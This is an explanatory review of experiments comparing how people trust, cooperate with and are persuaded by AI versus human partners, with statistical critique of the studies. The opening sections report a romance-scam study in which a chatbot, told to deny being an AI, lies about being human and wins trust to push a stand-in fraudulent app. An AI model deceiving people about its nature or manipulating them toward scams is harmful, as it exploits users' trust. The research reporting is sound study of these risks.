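Prada (August 2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that people in an experiment trusted a chatbot more than a human scammer. The experiment appears in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of frauds in which criminals befriend people online and, after weeks of messages, press them to put money into fake investments.

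Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged text messages with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person, and the other was a chatbot that ran on language models and had instructions to deny being an AI if asked. Both followed a similar plan for building trust, and all conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

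The volunteers reported more overall trust in the chatbot than in the person (p = 0.007), with the clearest differences in emotional trust and felt connection. They sent the chatbot 70% to 80% of their messages, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the person's.

Those percentages mean that ten of the 22 volunteers complied with the chatbot and four with the person. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who complied with the person also complied with the chatbot, and p = 0.18 if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may not have been equally appealing.

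The human partners, whom Prada's report wrongly calls scammers, were people from a university who had received six hours of training and took part during their regular work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* acknowledges that experienced criminals might have done better.

The volunteers thought both partners were human, so that belief can't explain why the chatbot did better than the human. The more likely cause is the chatbot's behavior, since volunteers described it as a good listener who was always positive and interested in them. The belief may still have been necessary for the friendship to develop, but testing that would have required a third partner whom the volunteers knew to be a chatbot.

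Several volunteers had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them dismissed it. After learning that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* attributes this to hindsight. The question was also much easier than the one the discussion groups had faced, because the volunteers had a week of messages to judge from and knew that exactly one partner was a machine.

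### Advice and appeals about charity

People can like and trust an AI without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others did not discuss it. The researchers truthfully told everyone who the adviser was and promised that the study involved no deception.

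| Adviser | Average donation out of £97 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences is significant, but advice could still have an effect. Based on the test statistics, donations after talking to the AI could have been from about £10 lower to £1 higher than with no adviser.

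Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). The AI wrote eight times as many words as the human advisers. It endorsed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers, and this tendency to agree may be why it influenced people so little. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

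All the participants with an AI adviser believed that it was an AI, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that it was human, even though the experimenters had promised to be honest. Excluding the doubters did not change the donation results. Still, researchers who now run experiments with human partners have to account for participants who think those partners are machines.

An AI instructed to persuade had a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers in an experiment with 2,888 people. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised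 it by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about another £1.

The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI, or ask which they thought it was. Comparing this result with the one from the lottery doesn't show that hiding the AI's identity made the difference, because the AI also had a different task, the sums were smaller, and the AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

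Evidence from the same project suggests that the AI's persuasiveness did not come from passing as human. In an experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AIs to the message length and writing speed of champion debaters. People rated the restricted AIs as more human-like than the unrestricted ones, by 7.5 points out of 100, but the restricted AIs changed opinions less and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

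### When the chatbot itself says what it is

One volunteer in the scam experiment asked the chatbot whether it was using AI to write its answers. It replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. The AI teammates also had instructions to keep pretending to be human if questioned.

Stories like this can't show how much a chatbot's denial that it is an AI matters, because every chatbot in these two experiments had the same instructions. The telephone experiments compared disclosure with silence, but neither included a chatbot that explicitly claimed to be a person. So there is little evidence on whether a chatbot's own claim to be human affects people as much as an experimenter's label does.

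A direct test would randomly assign chatbots to admit they are AI, deny it or change the subject when asked. People would ask before hearing the answer, so a researcher could fairly compare the three replies among those who asked. But only suspicious people would ask, so the result would apply only to them. A chatbot that claimed to be human without being asked would reach everyone else, though it might also make some of them suspicious.

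### What the law requires

As of December 2026, it is illegal in the European Union, Maine and Utah for a chatbot to pretend to be human where this could mislead customers, according to Aissist, a company that sells AI for customer service. California's AB 1609 will ban the practice for large businesses from 2027. Aissist adds that voice agents should identify themselves in the first line they speak, which is the timing that reduced sales the most in the 2019 experiment. It also cites figures from the communications company Twilio, in which 81% of brands say that their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers say that it does.

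## How robust the effect is

Results vary between experiments, but a meta-analysis can estimate the average effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, people dealt with one partner at a time, either a human or an artificial agent that did the task equally well. The agents included robots, virtual characters and simple programs.

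### What 146 studies found

The researchers sorted people's responses into 23 types and averaged each type separately. The table shows the six types most relevant to cooperation. A negative number means a lower value with an agent than with a human.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
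| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

These estimates are the same as those in the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues. The estimated effect on prosocial behaviour is fairly large. If generosity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person paired with a human would be more generous than one paired with an agent about 68 times in 100. But when people had something to lose, they relied on agents about as readily as on humans.

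The trust game in the American experiments by Karpus and colleagues shows the same split. Among second players, the share who repaid trust fell from 75% with a human to 34% with an AI (d of about −0.97). Among first players, the share who trusted rose from 74% with a human to 78% with an AI (d of about 0.12). Both values of d come from a standard conversion, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. Averaging the two values would suggest a moderate penalty that neither group showed.

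### How the categories shape the picture

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to classify because cooperation in it fits two of Zhou and colleagues' definitions. They define prosocial behaviour as voluntary action meant to benefit others, and strategic economic behaviour as deliberate choice in games where each player's decision affects the other. They add that fairness and reciprocity can influence strategic economic behaviour.

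The researchers chose the categories after collecting the results but before averaging any of them. The first author did most of the sorting, and two senior colleagues each checked a random 15%. They did not preregister the review. Nothing suggests that they chose categories to produce a pattern, but the contrast between generosity and strategy depends on how they defined the two categories. Combining them would give an average of about −0.32, weighted by the number of studies.

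The result for strategic choices is also compatible with a modest fall in cooperation. The lower end of the interval, a d of −0.18, corresponds to a fall from 50% to 42%. Dvorak and colleagues found a fall from 56% to 49% when ChatGPT decided for the partner, a d of about −0.16, which lies inside the interval. Their result and the meta-analysis therefore don't conflict, even though only one is statistically significant.

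Zhou and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favour "no difference" by about 4 to 1 for strategic choices and 13 to 1 for trust shown in behaviour. But the rival hypothesis assumes an even chance that the true effect is larger than 0.7 standard deviations, so the Bayes factors are good evidence against a large penalty and much weaker evidence against a small one.

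Payment is a bigger problem for the estimate of −0.65. The two partners had to be matched on task, role and performance, but not on who received the machine's earnings. Converted to d, the penalty in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment was roughly 0.16 when another participant received the machine's earnings and 0.51 when the instructions did not mention those earnings. Since most earlier studies did not mention the machine's earnings, much of the average drop in generosity may come from people seeing no point in giving money to a program.

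Small studies could have inflated the estimate too. The median study in the meta-analysis had 116 participants. With two groups of 58, a difference must reach about 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a small study of a weak effect either misses it or exaggerates it. If journals prefer significant results, the exaggerated ones are more likely to be published. Zhou and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, and they tested for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not test for it in prosocial behaviour. Nine unpublished studies of similar size that found no difference would halve the estimate. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of bias for most of the responses they could test. The two exceptions, task performance and people's tendency to align with a partner, had average effects close to zero.

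None of the 146 studies used generative AI. Zhou and colleagues searched for papers in February 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the few generative AI studies they found did not meet their criteria. They required the AI and human partners to perform equally, which is hard to achieve with a language model because it usually writes more than a person and often cooperates more. An experimenter can meet this requirement by changing only whether the partner is labeled human or AI, but then the partner need not be a language model. The meta-analysis is best read as a baseline from before current chatbots, supplemented by the experiments with GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and ChatGPT.

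### What other reviews measured

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues, found that people preferred AI to humans only when they thought the AI was more capable and the task didn't call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports that the studies had over 80,000 participants and that people tend to prefer an AI's forecast of a product's sales or its estimate of a painting's period. Anwar and Georgalos note that the preference was weaker in studies that measured what people did instead of what they said.

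Whether people prefer an AI is a different question from whether they cooperate with it. Someone can prefer an AI's sales forecast because it is more accurate and still keep all the money in a dictator game. For instance, selectors in Jiang and colleagues' study learned to choose bots because the bots paid better.

In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) reviewed 90 experiments in which people played economic games with computer players. He concluded that people usually act more selfishly and more rationally with a computer than with a person, and often learn to exploit it. He left out experiments that deceived participants, so people nearly always knew they were playing a computer. Most experimenters also told them exactly how it would play.

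In the public goods experiments he reviewed, people contributed around 50% less when the other players were computers. The label alone has produced a far smaller drop in recent public goods games, but these computers also behaved differently from people. They typically replayed choices that people had made in earlier sessions, so no contribution could influence them, and in most cases nobody received the computers' earnings. Economists designed the experiments this way to remove altruism and reciprocity, so that they could see how much people give only because they misunderstand the game. The 50% drop therefore reflects the loss of nearly every social reason to contribute.

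March also describes opposite results. In Andreoni and Miller's (1993) prisoner's dilemma experiment, people cooperated more when they knew there was a 50% chance that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat than when all partners were people. They expected such a computer to reward cooperation, and this outweighed any reluctance to cooperate with a machine.

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) reviewed 138 experiments from several disciplines and similarly concluded that people behave more rationally, and react less emotionally and socially, towards automated agents than towards humans. An earlier version (2020) says that both pleasure and anger are weaker. In one experiment, people who delegated a task enjoyed a good result less, and resented a bad one less, if an algorithm had done the work. That could make people less grateful to a cooperative AI and more forgiving of a disappointing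 one, as Tan and colleagues' investors were.

These reviews draw on overlapping sets of experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2020 version bases its claim that people share less with machines and feel less guilty about it mainly on one experiment with three games.

### Participants who doubt the label

Participants who doubt the label dilute its effect, so an experiment needs more people to detect it. In Mutzner and colleagues' study, 18.6% reported doubts. If the same share ignores the label, an experiment needs about 1.5 times as many participants (1/0.814²).

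Participants may also doubt that a partner is human more often than they doubt that it is an AI. In Maier and colleagues' study of advice about charity, everyone with an AI adviser believed it was an AI, but 36% of those with a human adviser did not believe it was human. If these doubters treated a supposed human just as they would treat an AI, a true penalty of ten percentage points would be measured as 6.4. This suspicion is likely to grow as chatbots become more common, so the measured penalty could shrink even if people's attitudes to machines stay the same.

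Rubo and Neumann (2025), who examined how researchers compare artificial agents with humans, recommend avoiding deceptive cover stories because they create their own problems of interpretation. One alternative, suggested by the experiments in March's review, is to have a computer replay earlier participants' decisions. The computer then behaves exactly as people did, and the experimenter can tell participants so. This works well in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the computer can't react to the participant. Participants who know that its choices came from people may also not see it as much of a machine.

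### Participants who drop out

Random assignment makes two groups comparable when people receive their labels. If people then drop out or researchers exclude them, the remaining groups may differ in more than the label.

Of the 310 people who started Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 64 did not complete the public goods game, six more left before the end, and the researchers removed four who failed a check that they had taken in the experimental treatment. When one person left during the game, the session ended for their whole group, so just over 20 departures could account for the 64. The final numbers under each label were nearly equal, which is reassuring, but people could still have left for different reasons. If the 24% missing under one label would have contributed 20 tokens more, on average, than the 24% missing under the other, including them would have moved the difference between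 the labels by almost 5 tokens, as much as the effect that the equivalence test was meant to rule out. There is no sign that this happened, and a gap of 20 tokens would be large.

Godazgar and colleagues analysed 2,234 of the 2,328 people in their 776 bargaining groups. They report dropout only for all labels together and acknowledge that it may have differed between labels. The few people missing from these groups could hardly explain an 18% difference in earnings on their own, but these counts don't include groups that the analysis left out entirely.

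Removing doubters carries the same risk, since people who doubt a "human" label may differ from those who doubt an "AI" label. Mutzner and colleagues therefore kept doubters in the main analysis and excluded them only as a check. Excluding doubters mattered in Makovi and colleagues' tests of messages about shared norms, where one effect was significant among people who believed the message but not when doubters were included.

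### Deciding for a human and an AI side by side

Researchers can save a lot of money by asking each participant to make one decision for each kind of partner. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so differences between generous and selfish people cancel out. If participants' two decisions have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many participants as one with separate groups.

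But the comparison itself can exaggerate the difference, as with Dvorak and colleagues' double question. Participants may also guess what the experiment is about and act accordingly.

In Godazgar and colleagues' data, players who faced one supposed human and one supposed AI made first offers about 0.80 points higher to the human. When both opponents had the same label, players with two supposed humans still offered each opponent 0.49 points more than players with two supposed AIs. About 60% of the gap therefore remained when players could not compare a human and an AI side by side. The rest is not necessarily an artefact, since a player with mixed opponents can also take points from the AI to win over the human.

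### Labels that say more than "human" or "AI"

Labelling a partner as human or machine can also change how competent people think it is. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated agents as less competent than humans even when both performed equally well. The gap was larger for physical robots (−0.67) than for virtual agents (−0.23), and was not significant when the agent and the human looked the same. In a game, people who think their partner is incompetent may defect because they expect it to make mistakes.

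Differences between these experiments may also partly reflect how participants understood the words used for their partner. Participants in 2017 read that their partner was a "bot", Wang and colleagues' students played "intelligent machines", and Anwar and Georgalos's participants knew they faced a chatbot running on a large language model. "Bot" may suggest a crude script, while a chatbot running on a large language model may suggest something that can follow an argument.

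Experiments that ask people to imagine an encounter may also exaggerate how differently people judge agents and humans. When they imagined the encounter, people gave agents much less responsibility for outcomes than they gave humans (−0.63), but in real encounters the difference was smaller and not significant (−0.19). People also rated agents much lower on qualities such as empathy and rapport in imagined encounters (−0.71), but there was no significant difference in real ones (0.08). Most of the evidence on the machine penalty comes from games with real partners and real money, so this problem affects it less than it affects surveys about attitudes to AI.

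### Who takes part

Of the 119 studies in the meta-analysis that reported a location, 50 took place in the United States alone. Several of the main experiments on the penalty, including those with S++ and the three-player bargaining game, also used online participants from the United States or North America.

Zhou and colleagues found no robust sign that continent, age or sex changed the difference between humans and agents. However, they couldn't test this for prosocial behaviour, where it matters most, because they looked for such influences only when results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Results from the nine studies of prosocial behaviour did not, but nine studies are too few to reveal much variation. Zhou and colleagues also found hardly any research outside Western countries and East Asia. In a more direct comparison by Karpus and colleagues, people in Japan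 exploited an AI less than Americans did, so American results may not hold everywhere.

### How many people a null result needs

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, comparing two cooperation rates p₁ and p₂ at that power takes this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

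Detecting the fall from 56% to 49% in Dvorak and colleagues' study requires 7.85 × 0.4963 / 0.0049, or about 800 people per group. Detecting a ten-point fall from around 50% requires about 390 per group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Few experiments with separate groups are that large. Mutzner and colleagues detected no effect of the label in their one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but they compared only 114 people with 122. If the label had lowered cooperation from 56% to 49%, they would have had about a 19% chance of detecting the drop. They could reliably detect only a drop of about 18 points or more. Their result makes a very large penalty unlikely but provides almost no evidence for or against one of the usual size.

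In the stag hunt, cooperation was six points lower with an AI in both Karpus and colleagues' experiment and Dvorak and colleagues', but only the second difference was significant. The two results are consistent, because the experiments differed in their power to detect a difference of that size. Karpus and colleagues had about 100 people per group and would have needed about 610, while Dvorak and colleagues had thousands of participants who each decided for both kinds of partner.

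Low power also distorts the positive results. With groups the size of Mutzner and colleagues', a difference has to be almost 13 points to be significant. If the true penalty were seven points, any significant penalty found in an experiment of that size would be at least nearly twice the true one. Small experiments can therefore produce a mix of large penalties and apparent null results even when the true penalty is always the same.

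Each of Wang and colleagues' groups had 144 students who made ten choices each, or 1,440 in all. These choices are not independent, because a student who cooperates once is likely to cooperate again. If any two choices by the same student have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,440 choices are equivalent to about 390 independent ones (1,440 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). That is just enough to detect a ten-point penalty, but far too few to reliably detect the four-point gap for fair agents.

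### What an equivalence test adds

Ruling out an effect with an equivalence test takes even more people than detecting one. To show that a label changes cooperation by less than seven points in either direction, an experiment needs about 870 people per group if the true effect is zero and about half of the people cooperate. In Mutzner and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the 90% confidence interval would have stretched about 11 points either side of the estimate, so no result could have passed an equivalence test with bounds of seven or even ten points.

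Their public goods game did pass, because contributions on a scale from 0 to 100 over ten rounds carry more information than a single yes-or-no choice. The bounds of 5 tokens correspond to about 0.24 standard deviations of people's average contributions. The penalty in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma was smaller, at about 0.16 standard deviations. The test therefore rules out a moderate immediate effect of the label, but not a small one.

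Mutzner and colleagues had planned to base their sample size on the effects in a pilot study. Those effects were close to zero, and detecting them would have required an unrealistic number of people, so they aimed for a sample large enough to detect a substantial change. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what size of effect would matter and recruiting enough people to rule it out.

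In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, cooperation was 8.4 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with humans, and the p-value implies a confidence interval from about zero to 17 points. Even without an equivalence test, and with only 234 people across four conditions, this is good evidence that cooperation with the AI was not lower overall. It is not evidence that the label had no effect, because the AI also played differently from the humans.

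### The results side by side

The table compares the main experiments on features that might explain their different results. "Points" are percentage points unless otherwise noted. A dash means the comparison did not include a human beneficiary.

| Experiment | Game | Talk | Rounds and feedback | Human beneficiary | Result with an AI, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | No | At least 50 with one partner, moves shown | Not mentioned | 10 points less cooperation |
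| Karpus and colleagues, US | Prisoner's dilemma | No | One | – | 13 points less cooperation |
| Karpus and colleagues, US | Trust game, second player | No | One, after the partner has trusted | Institution, in a follow-up | 41 points less repayment of trust |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Prisoner's dilemma | No | One | – | No difference detected |
| Bazazi and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | No | One with each of ten partners | – | 3 points less, not significant |
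| Dvorak and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | No | One, no feedback | Yes | 7 points less cooperation |
| Niszczota and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | Varied | One | – | 10 to 15 points less cooperation |
| Wang and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | One with each of ten partners | – | 4 points less with fair agents (not significant), 17 with cooperative ones, 27 with selfish ones |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Seven repeated games, moves shown | – | 8 points more cooperation, p = 0.051 |
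| Tan and colleagues | Trust game, first player | No | 20 with each partner, returns shown | – | Equal at first, then more investment |
| Jiang and colleagues | Choice of partner | Yes | 10 or 18, returns shown | – | With labels, chosen less at first and more later |
| von Schenk and colleagues | Dictator game and a related game | No | One | Varied | 6 points less generosity with a beneficiary, 15 when the instructions named none |
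| Fu and colleagues | Alternating offers | No | Ten, replies shown | Varied | Opening offers lower by 3.5 of 100 game points |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Three-player bargaining | No | Ten, offers shown | Delegate in half of the groups | 18% lower earnings for players labelled AI |
| Makovi and colleagues | Public goods, three supposed machines | No | 20, total shown | – | Contributions lower by 12% to 20% of the endowment |
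| Mutzner and colleagues | Public goods, one supposed AI | No | Ten, total shown | – | Immediate effect smaller than 5% of the endowment |

No single column in the table separates the positive results from the null ones. Cooperation was higher in some experiments with talk and lower in others, and the same is true of repeated play. The results differ more by role. People who decided whether to trust a partner, or which partner to choose, treated AI as well as humans or came to prefer it. Most of the clear penalties against AI came from people who could keep money at their partner's expense. But the experiments differ in several features at once, so comparing them can only suggest explanations.

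### Which explanations researchers have tested directly

The best-tested explanation is that people give machines less because nobody benefits from the machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues randomly varied who received those earnings and found that this accounted for most of the drop in generosity. March cites an earlier public goods experiment by Yamakawa and Okano (2016), in which people contributed more when some participants received the computer players' money. The evidence from bargaining is weaker. Having someone benefit from GPT-5.4's earnings had no clear effect on the offers it received, and the comparison of delegates with independent agents was inconclusive.

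Niszczota and colleagues varied both the partner and whether people could talk to it. Talk raised cooperation with both kinds of partner but the penalty remained, so talk alone probably doesn't explain why Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty. Talk combined with repeated play with a dependable partner might explain it, but no experiment in the table varied all of these. Wang and colleagues varied the AI's character within one experiment, and people responded strongly to it.

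Makovi and colleagues found about the same penalty whether the feedback showed individual contributions or just the total, but they tested this only in groups where all three partners were supposedly machines. Nobody has yet tested it in a mixed group.

In the three-player bargaining game, the presence of other people did not protect a machine from being penalised. Players there could offer the AI less without offering the human less. Godazgar and colleagues estimate that being labelled AI cost a player 10.0 pence a round against two opponents labelled AI, 12.1 pence against one labelled AI and one labelled human, and 14.7 pence against two labelled human. This fits the idea that people penalise a machine when they can do so without hurting anyone else, but the bargaining game differs from the public goods games in too many ways to prove it.

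The role of experience is even less certain. The penalty lasted 50 rounds with S++ and showed little sign of change over ten rounds of bargaining, whereas Jiang and colleagues' selectors came to prefer the bots. No experiment in the table compared people new to dealing with AI with people who had done so for months. None compared an older program like S++ with a current language model in the same game, with the same label and the same moves, so it is still unknown whether the newer results differ because the technology changed or because the games did.
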